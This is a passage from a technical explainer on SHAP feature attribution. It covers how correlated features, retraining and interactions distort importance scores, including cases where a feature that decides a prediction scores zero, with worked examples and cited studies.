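When features are correlated but not identical, ridge also gives weight to features that play no part in the outcome. Suppose the outcome equals $x_1$ exactly, and $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. A penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ gives weights of 0.73 on $x_1$ and 0.23 on $x_2$, and $\lambda = 1$ gives 0.37 and 0.28. The fitted model depends on $x_2$, so marginal SHAP is right to give it a score. Linear regression without a penalty doesn't pull the weights toward each other. Its weights for near-copies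 can vary widely from sample to sample, since a correlation of 0.99 between two features multiplies the variance of each weight by about 50.

Lasso penalizes the absolute sizes of the weights instead of their squares, so ten weights of 0.1 get the same penalty as a single weight of 1. The usual algorithm adjusts one weight at a time and gives all the weight to the first copy it reaches. When the copies are only approximate, the weight tends to go to the column that happens to track the outcome best in the sample, and that column can differ in another sample.

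*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) goes too far in stating that lasso keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group, however weak the correlation. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.9, and each has a true coefficient of 0.5. A lasso penalty of 0.2 times the sum of the absolute weights, added to the average squared error, leaves both with a weight of about 0.45.

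A random forest averages many decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the rows and usually limited to a random subset of the features at each split. If the subset includes only one month's balance, the tree can't split on the others, so the balance it uses varies from split to split. Caraker and colleagues calculate that each of $m$ interchangeable features gets about $1/m$ of the splits, and that the differences between their shares shrink as the number of trees grows. By the linearity axiom, a forest's SHAP values are the average of its trees' SHAP values, so the credit is spread in much the same way.

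Gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost, builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors that remain. Caraker and colleagues argue that this favors whichever correlated feature the first tree splits on. In their simplified model, that feature gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many splits as a feature correlated with it at $\rho$, or 5.3 times as many at a correlation of 0.9. When they trained XGBoost on simulated data with that correlation, the ratio was only 2.0 for trees with a single split, 1.3 for depth three and 2.5 for depth ten. They describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction. Real boosted models seem to divide their splits unevenly among correlated features, but much more evenly than lasso divides its weight.

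The same three researchers tested the mechanism more directly in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026). They used groups of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. As they added trees to one boosted model, the leading feature's share of its group's importance grew steadily. The share stayed flat when they averaged the scores of separately trained models with the same total number of trees.

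The table applies these patterns to the ten balances, assuming that the balances are exact copies of each other, that the total weight is 1 in every model, and that boosting gives the leading column twice as much credit as each of the others.

| Training method | Marginal SHAP, largest copy | Marginal SHAP, each other copy | Conditional SHAP, each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
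| Lasso | 0.80 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Random forest with many trees | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Job tenure, at 0.24, outranks every balance except the one that lasso selects. Conditional SHAP gives the same scores for all four models because it splits credit equally among exact copies, while marginal SHAP gives scores that differ between models. Under lasso, the nine zeros correctly show that the model ignores those columns, but they do not mean that those nine months of balances had nothing to do with default.

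In neural networks, the random starting weights are another source of arbitrariness. Training updates the weights on two identical inputs by the same amount, so without a penalty on the weights, the initial difference between them stays the same.

### A simulation with known coefficients

In June 2026, Bank Underground, a blog by Bank of England staff, published a simulation of how correlation affects importance rankings. In *Explainability in machine learning*, Cickovic and Serafino generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, where the median absolute correlation was about 0.20 and a few relationships were much stronger. In both, the outcome was a linear combination of the features plus noise.

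The study fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network to each dataset. It then ranked the features by SHAP, permutation importance, LIME (which fits a simple model around one case) and partial dependence plots (which show the average prediction as one feature varies). It compared each ranking of the top ten features with the ranking implied by the coefficients used to generate the data, and repeated the whole procedure 500 times.

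The rank correlations were close to 1 when the features were independent, but with correlated features the medians typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative rank correlations. For comparison, moving the top feature of ten to last place gives a rank correlation of 0.45. In many runs, one of the three most important features fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

Cickovic and Serafino conclude that correlation can obscure the "real drivers of a model's behaviour". But they compared the rankings with the coefficients used to generate the data, and a fitted model can rely on the features in different proportions. The ridge model above had weights of 0.73 and 0.23, although only $x_1$ affected the outcome. Marginal SHAP scores would correctly reflect those weights, but this test would count the score for $x_2$ as an error. The simulation therefore can't distinguish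 errors in SHAP from reliance that training spread over correlated features.

The linear regressions could help separate the two, because their weights are visible. With 50,000 rows, a regression should recover the coefficients closely unless the noise is heavy or some features are nearly linear combinations of others. If the features are also on the same scale, marginal SHAP should rank them correctly. But the range of 0.3 to 0.8 pools all four methods and all four models, and the text gives no separate figure for SHAP.

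The post also doesn't state which variant of SHAP it tested or what background data it used. It describes conditional SHAP as a computationally intensive alternative, which suggests it used a different variant. But for random forests and boosted trees, the SHAP software may have defaulted to the tree-path version.

The simulation is better evidence about another use of importance rankings, learning what drives an outcome in the world. A bank that used them to learn what causes default could be badly misled, even when most correlations are weak. *Accuracy of explanations of machine learning models for credit decisions*, a study from Spain's central bank, also tested whether SHAP recovered the importance built into synthetic data. Its results were more favorable to SHAP, which identified the relevant features better than permutation importance did.

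### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Most training methods make random choices, so two runs on the same data can produce models that predict equally well but rely on different correlated features. Caraker and colleagues prove that in that case no feature ranking can at once match every model, stay the same across retraining and put every pair of features in order. Suppose one good model relies more on income than on savings, and another relies more on savings. A single ranking that puts either feature above the other is wrong for one of the models. The proof assumes that such a pair of models exists, and only experiments can show how common that is.

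Researchers trained 50 XGBoost models with different random seeds on the Breast Cancer Wisconsin dataset, which has 30 measurements of cell nuclei from 569 tumor samples. The "worst" (largest) perimeter and "worst" area have a correlation of 0.98, and their order under mean absolute SHAP flipped 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Each seed also changed the split between training and test data. When they kept the data the same and varied only the seed, 102 of the 435 pairs of features still flipped more than 10% of the time.

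A flip can come from a small change in the scores. Averaged over all 50 models, worst perimeter and worst area had nearly equal mean absolute SHAP values, at 0.940 and 0.901. Correlation alone wasn't enough to make a pair unstable. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but flipped only 2% of the time, because one was clearly more important than the other. The researchers found no unstable pairs in data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club. The borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much.

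Changing the random seed makes no difference if XGBoost uses all rows and columns for every tree, because training is then deterministic. The importance ranking of two copies of a feature is still arbitrary, but this only shows when the data changes. When Caraker and colleagues trained such models on 50 different subsamples of the rows, the rankings of 45 feature pairs were unstable.

In *First-Mover Bias*, Caraker and colleagues used marginal SHAP with 100 background rows to measure how well whole feature rankings agreed across 50 runs. In each run, they kept the best of 30 boosted models with different settings, as a practitioner might, so differences between runs reflect changes in settings as well as seeds. The table gives the average rank correlation between runs, where 1 means identical rankings.

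| Data | Features | Best single boosted model | Average over up to 30 retrained boosted models | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no correlation | 50 | 0.972 | 0.975 | not listed |
| Simulated, correlation 0.95 within groups | 50 | 0.952 | 0.980 | not listed |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.922 |
| Superconductor | 81 | 0.840 | 0.924 | not listed |
| California Housing | 8 | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.998 |

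In the simulated data, strong correlation lowered agreement between rankings by only 0.02. The 50 features came in groups of five with equal importance, and most groups clearly differed from one another in importance, so swaps within a group barely affected the overall ranking. The Breast Cancer rankings changed far more. On the Superconductor data, where models predict the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting, the models' typical error hardly varied (9.22, plus or minus 0.11), but their rankings clearly differed.

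The paper also compares these models with a single boosted model of about 15,000 trees, whose rankings agreed even less. At a correlation of 0.95, its agreement score was 0.927, which the researchers attribute to the advantage of the first feature chosen. But it already scored lower than the other models with no correlation, at 0.955, and it predicted less accurately throughout, so most of the gap must have some other cause.

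In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 changed order in the importance ranking in more than 10% of the models. This condition is easier to meet when there are many pairs, and it held for 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% of the rest. The survey didn't check uncorrelated pairs, so it doesn't show how much of the instability is due to correlation.

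The consequences can be larger for individual predictions. The same researchers simulated 10,000 loan applications with five kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, correlated at 0.7. They trained 25 models and looked at the top-scoring reason for each rejection. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, that reason depended on which model the lender used.

A single feature's rank can also vary widely between models even when their rankings agree closely overall. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, using the same settings but different seeds. The models were almost equally accurate, with an area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking) between 0.774 and 0.781. Agreement among the 100 feature rankings was 0.98 out of 1, and the credit limit ranked first in 96 of them.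 But an indicator of revolving credit in August took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. The data contain similar indicators for other months, so redundancy is a plausible cause, though Lin and Wang did not test it.

Some changes in ranking come from SHAP's sampling rather than from retraining. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, varied the two separately. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows, and sampling caused more on datasets with about 45,000. On one of the larger datasets, they kept a neural network fixed and reran SHAP with new samples of 100 background rows, and the top feature differed in 43% of comparisons. In a similar check by Caraker and colleagues on the Breast Cancer data, most of the instability came from differences between the models. Retraining a neural network made 87% of pairs unstable,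 while rerunning SHAP on one network with new samples of 50 rows made only 11% unstable.

Training settings can systematically change how features rank. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) fitted 10,000 ridge-penalized logistic regressions to tell tumors from normal tissue by gene activity, using 100 penalty strengths on each of 100 splits of the data. Models with strong and weak penalties differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, yet the gene HMGCS2 ranked in the top 50 in 73 of the 100 splits under strong penalties and in none under weak ones. Correlation between genes could explain this, though Bensmail does not isolate it as the cause. A strong ridge penalty makes each feature's weight follow its own association with the outcome, while a weak one lets the weight reflect what the feature adds to the others.

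Another explanation for disagreement between equally good models is that they come from different families. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports 93,510 comparisons, across 24 datasets, between models that gave the same predictions. In 35% of them, the rank correlation between the two models' SHAP values was below 0.5, and disagreement was greater between families, such as trees and linear models, than within them. Thackshanaramana attributes this to interactions, which trees can represent and linear models cannot, and argues that models from the same family converge on the same SHAP values as the data grow. Exact copies of a feature are a counterexample to the convergence claim, because two models that use different copies make the same predictions on any amount of data but get different marginal SHAP values. Redundancy can therefore also cause disagreement,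 even when neither model contains an interaction.

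## How interactions are divided among features and can cancel main effects

A feature can get a small SHAP score even when it is unrelated to every other feature. If its effect depends on the values of other features, SHAP divides the joint effect among all the features involved, and the feature's share can cancel its effect by itself. The examples below use marginal SHAP, except those labeled as conditional SHAP.

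### Main effects and interactions

A feature does not interact with the others if the model is the sum of two functions, one of that feature alone and one of the rest. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition. The credit model $3x_1 + 2x_2$ has no interactions, but the product $x_1x_2$ has one because the effect of raising $x_1$ depends on $x_2$.

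One can write any model as a constant plus main effects, two-way interactions, three-way interactions and so on:

$$f(x) = f_\varnothing + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots + f_{1\dots d}(x).$$

The equation alone does not settle what the components are, since one could move part of $f_{12}$ that depends only on $x_1$ into $f_1$ and leave the sum unchanged. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, settle it with the value function of marginal SHAP:

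$$f_\varnothing = v(\varnothing), \quad f_i = v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing), \quad f_{ij} = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\varnothing).$$

Higher components follow the same pattern. Each one is what a set of features contributes jointly, beyond everything that its smaller subsets already explain. With these components, the marginal SHAP value is

$$\phi_i = f_i + \frac12 \sum_j f_{ij} + \frac13 \sum_{j<k} f_{ijk} + \dots + \frac1d f_{1\dots d},$$

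where the sums run over the other features. A feature gets all of its main effect, half of each two-way interaction it takes part in, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on.

The fractions come from the random order in which features arrive. A coalition's value is the sum of all the components whose features it contains, so a three-way interaction enters the total only when the last of its three features arrives. Each of the three has a one-in-three chance of being last.

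In the tree that predicts a risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough, for example, the average risk is 20 when the symptoms are independent. It rises to 40 when one symptom is known to be present, so each symptom has a main effect of 20. The interaction is $80 - 40 - 40 + 20 = 20$, and SHAP gives half of it to each symptom, which brings each score to 30.

Hu and Wang (2023), in *Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information*, derive the same equal split for independent features from an older decomposition, the functional ANOVA. They note that the functional ANOVA gives no such simple formula when features are dependent. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright avoid that restriction by choosing components that match marginal SHAP. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) describes a conditional decomposition, which replaces the marginal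 value function with the conditional one and underlies conditional SHAP. Both the marginal and conditional decompositions give each feature half of a two-way interaction and a third of a three-way one, but their components can differ greatly when features are correlated.

### Small shares of large interactions

Let $k$ independent features each be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the model multiply them:

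$$f(x) = x_1 x_2 \cdots x_k.$$

While any feature is unknown, the product is as likely to be $-1$ as $+1$, so its expected value is 0. The last feature revealed therefore gets credit for the entire output, and the others get none. Each feature comes last in $1/k$ of the orderings, so its score has size $1/k$, even though flipping the sign of any one feature reverses the output.

With ten features, each scores 0.1. Now add an eleventh feature, also $+1$ or $-1$, with a weight of 0.2:

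$$f(x) = x_1 x_2 \cdots x_{10} + 0.2\,x_{11}.$$

The new feature scores 0.2, twice as much as any of the others. But flipping it changes the output by only 0.4, while flipping any of the others changes it by 2. The sizes of the scores are the same for every input, so averaging them over a dataset doesn't change them. An analyst who discarded all features scoring below 0.15 would keep only $x_{11}$, which accounts for about 4% of the output's variance.

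With two features, the product is XOR ("one or the other but not both") with the values coded differently. Raskutti and colleagues use XOR to show that a feature can be statistically unrelated to the outcome by itself and still help determine it once the other feature is known. With a product of ten features, even knowing nine of them gives no information about the output.

Division by ten is an extreme case. A decision tree can create interactions only among features it splits on along the same path, so an XGBoost model with a maximum depth of four has no interactions among more than four features, as Hu and Wang point out. They add that higher-order interactions are usually weak in practice. In *INSTASHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) agree for tabular data, where models limited to interactions among a few features often predict as well as unrestricted ones.

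For images, however, Enouen and Liu found that restricting interactions left models much less accurate. Their unrestricted neural network recognized 200 species of birds with 65.0% accuracy. A version that could only add up separate contributions from small patches of the image reached 33.2%, and one that could combine patches within three-by-three blocks reached 46.8%. Enouen and Liu acknowledge that better training might narrow the gap, but the gap suggests that the unrestricted network relies on interactions that are larger or span greater distances.

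Even a two-way interaction can supply all of a feature's score. Hiabu and colleagues trained XGBoost to predict bicycle rentals and found no main effect for whether it was a working day. Working days had more rentals in the morning and fewer at night and around noon. These differences cancel when averaged over the hours, so the feature's score comes entirely from its shares of interactions.

### When a main effect and an interaction cancel

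Division makes a score smaller but cannot make it zero. Cancellation can. Hiabu and colleagues give the example

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2,$$

where both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.3. Consider the input $(1, -0.7)$, for which the output is $-1.1$. The coalitions have the values

$$v(\varnothing) = 0.6, \quad v(\{1\}) = 1, \quad v(\{2\}) = -0.7, \quad v(\{1,2\}) = -1.1.$$

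If $x_1$ arrives first, it raises the expected output by 0.4. If it arrives second, it lowers the output by 0.4. The average is zero. In terms of components, the main effect of $x_1$ is 0.4 and the interaction is $-0.8$, so half of the interaction cancels the main effect exactly:

$$\phi_1 = 0.4 + \tfrac12(-0.8) = 0.$$

The other feature, $x_2$, scores $-1.7$, which is the whole difference between the prediction and the average. Yet the output at this input also depends on $x_1$, because setting $x_1$ to 0 and leaving $x_2$ unchanged changes the output from $-1.1$ to $-0.7$.

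Correlation plays a part even in marginal SHAP, because features that are absent together come from the same row of data. The average of their product is therefore their correlation, $r$, and the average prediction is $2r$. This gives

$$f_1 = x_1 - 2r, \qquad f_{12} = 2x_1x_2 + 2r, \qquad \phi_1 = x_1 + x_1x_2 - r.$$

If the features were uncorrelated, the same input to the same model would give $x_1$ a score of 0.3 instead of 0. But cancellation can also occur without correlation. With $r = 0$, the score is $x_1(1 + x_2)$, which is zero whenever $x_2 = -1$, even though raising $x_1$ by 1 at those inputs lowers the output by 1.

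Hu and Wang prove that, in a model with no interactions among three or more features, a feature's marginal SHAP value is the average of what the feature adds when no other feature is known and what it adds when all the others are known. If these two amounts are equal in size and opposite in sign, the SHAP value is zero, however large the amounts are.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the danger with an invented admissions model,

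$$f(g, d) = g + d - 2gd,$$

where gender $g$ is $-1$ for men and $1$ otherwise, department $d$ is $-1$ or $1$, and the college admits anyone with an output above zero. Suppose that gender and department are independent and that both values of each are equally common. A woman who applies to department 1 gets an output of 0 and a rejection, and both of her SHAP values are zero. A man who applies there gets an output of 2 and a place.

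Gender's score, $g(1 - d)$, is zero for everyone in department 1, including the man, so SHAP attributes his admission entirely to his department. An auditor who looked only at applicants to this department would see no sign of gender in the SHAP values, although gender alone decides who gets in. Researchers have also used formal logic to construct classifiers in which a feature decides the prediction but has a SHAP score of exactly zero.

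Cancellation occurs in models trained on real data too. Kumar and colleagues trained a small decision tree to predict whether an office was occupied, using the hour of the day and the light level. For a light reading of 320 at hour 10, the average prediction was 0.24, and the coalitions had these values:

| What is known | Expected probability that the office is occupied |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.24 |
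| Hour only | 0.25 |
| Light only | 0.40 |
| Hour and light | 0.01 |

Adding the light reading before the hour raises the probability by 0.16, while adding it after the hour lowers the probability by 0.24. Light's score is the average of these two changes, only $-0.04$, even though the reading lowers the probability from 0.25 to almost zero once the hour is known.

### Why mean absolute SHAP does not undo the cancellation

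Ignoring the sign of each score does nothing about cancellation within a single score, because the main effect and the interaction shares have already been added together. In the notation above, the bar for feature $i$ has length

$$\mathbb{E}\left|\,\sum_{T \ni i} \frac{1}{|T|} f_T(x_T)\right|,$$

where the sum covers every component that involves the feature. Hiabu and colleagues suggest taking the absolute value of each component first and adding afterwards:

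$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{T \ni i} \frac{1}{|T|} \bigl|f_T(x_T)\bigr|\right].$$

For $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ with independent, normally distributed features, this raises the bar for $x_1$ from 0.93 to 1.43.

The alternative still divides interactions, however. Hiabu and colleagues tested both measures on the function

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_3 + x_2x_3 - 2x_2x_3x_4.$$

The usual SHAP chart ranked $x_1$ and $x_3$ as equally important, above $x_2$ and $x_4$. The table gives exact values, assuming all four features are independent and each is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$.

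| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP | Absolute values taken first | Average change in output when the feature flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 |
| $x_2$ | 0.67 | 1.17 | 4 |
| $x_3$ | 1.08 | 2.17 | 4 |
| $x_4$ | 0.67 | 0.67 | 4 |

Flipping $x_4$ always changes the output by 4, twice as much as flipping $x_1$. But $x_4$ has the shorter bar under both measures because it takes part in only one three-way interaction and gets a third of it. The alternative measure raises the score of $x_2$ because its two interaction shares sometimes have opposite signs. It doesn't raise the score of $x_4$, which involves no cancellation.

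### SHAP interaction values

One way to recover what a single score leaves out is to report interactions separately. Lundberg and colleagues proposed *SHAP interaction values*, which replace the list of scores for a prediction with a table that has a row and a column for every feature. For two features $i$ and $j$ and a coalition $S$ that contains neither, they calculate how much the contribution of $i$ changes when $j$ is also present:

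$$\nabla_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S).$$

They average this over coalitions with Shapley-style weights and give half to each feature:

$$\Phi_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{2\,(d-1)!}\,\nabla_{ij}(S).$$

Whatever remains of the feature's SHAP value goes on the diagonal of the table as its main effect:

$$\Phi_{ii} = \phi_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \Phi_{ij}.$$

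At the input $(1, -0.7)$ in the earlier example, this gives $\Phi_{12} = -0.4$ and $\Phi_{11} = 0.4$, which add up to the score of zero.

For decision trees, Lundberg and colleagues compute the table by running their fast algorithm twice for each feature, once with the feature present and once with it absent. The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of features but remains manageable.

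The table is exact only if the model has no interactions among three or more features. For the product of ten features, with all inputs at $+1$, each $\Phi_{ij}$ is $1/18$. A feature has nine partners, so its diagonal entry is

$$\Phi_{ii} = \frac{1}{10} - \frac{9}{18} = -0.4.$$

The method thus assigns a main effect of $-0.4$ to a feature that has none. Enouen and Liu list the coefficients that produce this error. For a three-way interaction, the diagonal entry includes $-1/6$ of the interaction.

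*n-Shapley values* extend the idea to interactions among up to $n$ features. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that they reproduce the exact decomposition when $n$ equals the total number of features. With ten features, that decomposition has up to 1,023 components for each prediction, too many for a useful summary.

### Shapley residuals

Kumar and colleagues proposed *Shapley residuals*, which measure how far a feature is from making the same contribution to every coalition. They place the coalitions at the corners of a cube with one dimension per feature. Each edge connects two coalitions that differ by one feature, and the change in value along the edge is that feature's contribution.

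For feature $i$, they keep the contributions on its own edges and set all the others to zero. They call the result $\nabla_i v$. No value function may produce exactly these changes, so they find the one that comes closest in the least-squares sense, $v_i$, and define the residual as the mismatch:

$$r_i = \nabla_i v - \nabla v_i.$$

Here $\nabla v_i$ lists the changes in $v_i$ along all the edges. The SHAP value is the total change in $v_i$ from no features to all of them, so the residual is what the SHAP value leaves out.

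The residual is zero if and only if the feature adds the same amount to every coalition. With two features, the residual's length is half the difference between what the feature adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. For $x_1$ at $(1, -0.7)$, the length is 0.4, so the feature has an effect even though its score is zero. In the office data, the light readings with near-zero scores also had large residuals.

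Residuals are also useful for larger scores. Kumar and colleagues compare the models $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ and $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ for independent, normally distributed features. At $(1, 1, 1)$, every feature scores 1 in both models, but raising $x_2$ by 1 adds 1 to the output of the first model and 2 to the output of the second. All residuals are zero in the first model, while those of $x_2$ and $x_3$ are nonzero in the second. Residuals can also be computed for sets of features. The residual for $x_2$ and $x_3$ together is zero, which shows that they interact only with each other.

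Unlike the table of interaction values, a residual reflects interactions of every size, but by itself it does not show which other features are involved. Computing it also requires the value of every coalition, which limits the method to about 20 or 30 features. Kumar and colleagues had not tested whether people make better decisions when they see residuals, and they warn that users may misread residuals as they do SHAP values.

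### Interaction in the model and redundancy in the data

Under conditional SHAP, a large residual or interaction value may have nothing to do with an interaction in the model. Take the applicant with income and savings both at 1, a correlation of 0.9 and the model $3x_1 + x_2$. Conditional SHAP gives the coalitions the values 3.9 for income, 3.7 for savings and 4 for both, with an average prediction of 0. The interaction component is therefore

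$$4 - 3.9 - 3.7 = -3.6.$$

Adding half of the negative interaction component to each feature's main effect lowers the scores to the 2.1 and 1.9 given earlier. The model only adds its two inputs, but the component is still negative because income and savings carry much of the same information, which the two main effects count twice. In the marginal decomposition, the same component is zero.

Enouen and Liu, who work with conditional SHAP, call this a *redundant* interaction. In a *synergistic* interaction, by contrast, features jointly determine the output in a way that none of them does alone. They classify a component as synergistic if it tends to rise with the model's output (positive covariance) and redundant if it tends to fall as the output rises (negative covariance).

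A component can contain both, and the sign shows only which is stronger. Enouen and Liu work through the model $x + xy$ for two standard normal features with correlation $\rho$. The covariance of the interaction component with the output is

$$1 - 4\rho^2,$$

which turns negative when the correlation exceeds 0.5. The product $xy$ is still in the model at that point, and the model still depends on it. The classification has changed only because the information the features share now outweighs what they contribute jointly.

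SHAP values do not show either type separately. Enouen and Liu prove that SHAP values can distinguish between all the models under consideration only if none of those models has interactions of either type. Even marginal SHAP can give the same values for models that respond differently when one feature changes. Suppose there are ten features, each $+1$ or $-1$. If the features are independent and the model multiplies them, each has a SHAP value of 0.1 when all are $+1$. If they are copies of one another and the model averages them, each also has a SHAP value of 0.1. Flipping one feature changes the output from 1 to $-1$ in the first model, but only from 1 to 0.8 in the second.

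Enouen and Liu look for both types in real data by comparing an additive model (a sum of functions that each take one feature), an additive model with a limited number of interactions, and a neural network.

| Task | Measure | Additive model | With limited interactions | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | Unexplained variance | 17.4% | 6.23% | 6.59% |
| Tree species in a forest | Accuracy | 72.4% | 82.2% | 80.4% |

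Enouen and Liu present the bicycle data as a case of synergy, mainly between the hour and whether it is a working day, and the forest data as a case of redundancy, because altitude and soil type are correlated. The correlation is real, but the accuracy figures are not evidence of redundancy. Redundancy alone would not make an additive model less accurate, because a model such as $3x_1 + x_2$ is additive however strongly its features are correlated. The additive model's lower accuracy on the forest data therefore suggests that there are interactions as well as redundancy. For the same reason, checking whether an additive model predicts worse than the original, as Enouen and Liu recommend, can miss cases in which redundancy alone makes a score small.

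In *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024) address the same problem for scores that measure how much a feature helps predict an outcome. They split each score into the feature's standalone contribution, a part due to interactions, and a part due to dependence between features. They prove that this split is unique.

### Whether interactions should be divided equally

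The equal division of interactions follows from Shapley's axioms. Consider a value function that equals $c$ when a coalition contains all of a given set of $k$ features, and zero otherwise. All $k$ features make the same contributions, so by symmetry they get equal scores. Features outside the set never change the value, so they get zero. By efficiency, the scores add up to $c$, so each of the $k$ features gets $c/k$. Any value function is a constant plus a sum of such pieces, so by linearity a feature's total score is the sum of its scores on the pieces.

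This is a strong argument against any unequal split. In the product of ten features, there is no reason to give one feature more credit than another. Lundberg and colleagues also found some support for equal division when they showed 34 online participants the fever and cough tree and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in risk between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, while some participants gave more to fever and fewer gave more to cough. But because they were asked to divide a fixed amount, their answers are little evidence about whether importance is something to divide.

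Verdinelli and Wasserman see no reason to expect feature importances to add up to a fixed total, especially when features interact. They also question why a feature's importance should depend on what it adds to small sets of other features, since most models with only a few of the features would predict badly. And they doubt that a score ten times as large means a feature is ten times as important.

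They study how important features are for predicting an outcome across a population, not credit for a single prediction, but the product of ten features illustrates the disagreement there as well. Suppose the outcome equals the product, so that its variance is 1. Removing any one feature makes the best possible prediction always 0, so the model explains none of the variance. LOCO is therefore 1 for every feature. These ten values add up to ten times the outcome's variance, which violates the efficiency axiom. Shapley's rule gives each feature 0.1, even though removing any one of them would eliminate all of the model's accuracy.

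## When a feature that decides a prediction scores zero

SHAP can give a feature a score of zero even when that feature's value alone determines the prediction. Xuanxiang Huang, Olivier Létoffé and Joao Marques-Silva have constructed models in which this happens, and they argue that SHAP misleads people about individual predictions. The features in their examples are independent, so marginal and conditional SHAP give the same scores, and redundancy cannot be the cause.

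### Features that guarantee an output

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, start from sets of features that guarantee an output. A set $S$ guarantees the output at an input $x$ if every input that agrees with $x$ on $S$ gets the same output:

$$f(z) = f(x) \quad \text{for all } z \text{ with } z_S = x_S.$$

For numerical outputs, "the same" can mean within a chosen tolerance. The set of all features always guarantees the output, so the interesting sets are the minimal ones, which lose the guarantee if any feature is dropped. A feature is *relevant* to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set.

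Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a high income, or who has both savings and a guarantor. For an applicant with all three, the smallest sets of features that guarantee approval are income alone, and savings together with the guarantor. All three features are relevant because each belongs to one of these sets. For an applicant with a high income but no savings or guarantor, only income is relevant.

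Relevance can be defined equivalently in terms of changes. A feature is relevant if and only if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values can be changed to get a different output, where minimal means that changing only some of those features is not enough. The model therefore depends on every relevant feature, because changing the others in such a set leaves the output the same, and changing the relevant feature as well gives a different output. But a model can also depend on a feature that is irrelevant to a particular prediction, as it does on savings for the second applicant.

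### A regression tree with two features

Létoffé and colleagues' simplest example has two independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the model

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_1 = 1, \\ -\tfrac12 & \text{if } x_1 = 0 \text{ and } x_2 = 0, \\ \tfrac32 & \text{if } x_1 = 0 \text{ and } x_2 = 1. \end{cases}$$

At the input $(1, 1)$ the output is 1, and the first feature guarantees it. The second guarantees nothing, since the output could be 1 or 3/2 when $x_2 = 1$. The coalitions have the values

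$$v(\varnothing) = \tfrac34, \quad v(\{1\}) = 1, \quad v(\{2\}) = \tfrac12\left(1 + \tfrac32\right) = \tfrac54, \quad v(\{1,2\}) = 1,$$

and the SHAP values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\left(1 - \tfrac34\right) + \tfrac12\left(1 - \tfrac54\right) = \tfrac18 - \tfrac18 = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac54 - \tfrac34\right) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = \tfrac14.$$

The feature that fixes the output scores zero because its share of an interaction cancels its main effect, and the irrelevant feature gets all the credit. In a three-feature tree from the same paper, the feature that guarantees the output again scores 0, while the two irrelevant features score 0.08 and $-0.5$.

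Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, trace the problem to the coalitions that SHAP averages over, some of which they think should not count. The two-feature tree shows what they have in mind. Replace the outputs $-1/2$ and $3/2$ with any numbers $a$ and $b$. The scores at $(1,1)$ become

$$\phi_1 = \frac{4 - a - 3b}{8}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{b - a}{8}.$$

The values $a$ and $b$ are the model's outputs when $x_1 = 0$. Changing them does not affect the output at $(1,1)$, and $x_1 = 1$ still guarantees that output, yet the first feature's score there can take any value. The score is zero whenever $a + 3b = 4$. Even in the original tree, the same feature scores 0.5 at $(1, 0)$, where it guarantees the same output.

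The example does not need abrupt jumps between a few outputs. Létoffé and colleagues also give a family of continuous models with bounded slopes. One member, rearranged to make its structure visible, takes two independent features that are uniform between 0 and 2:

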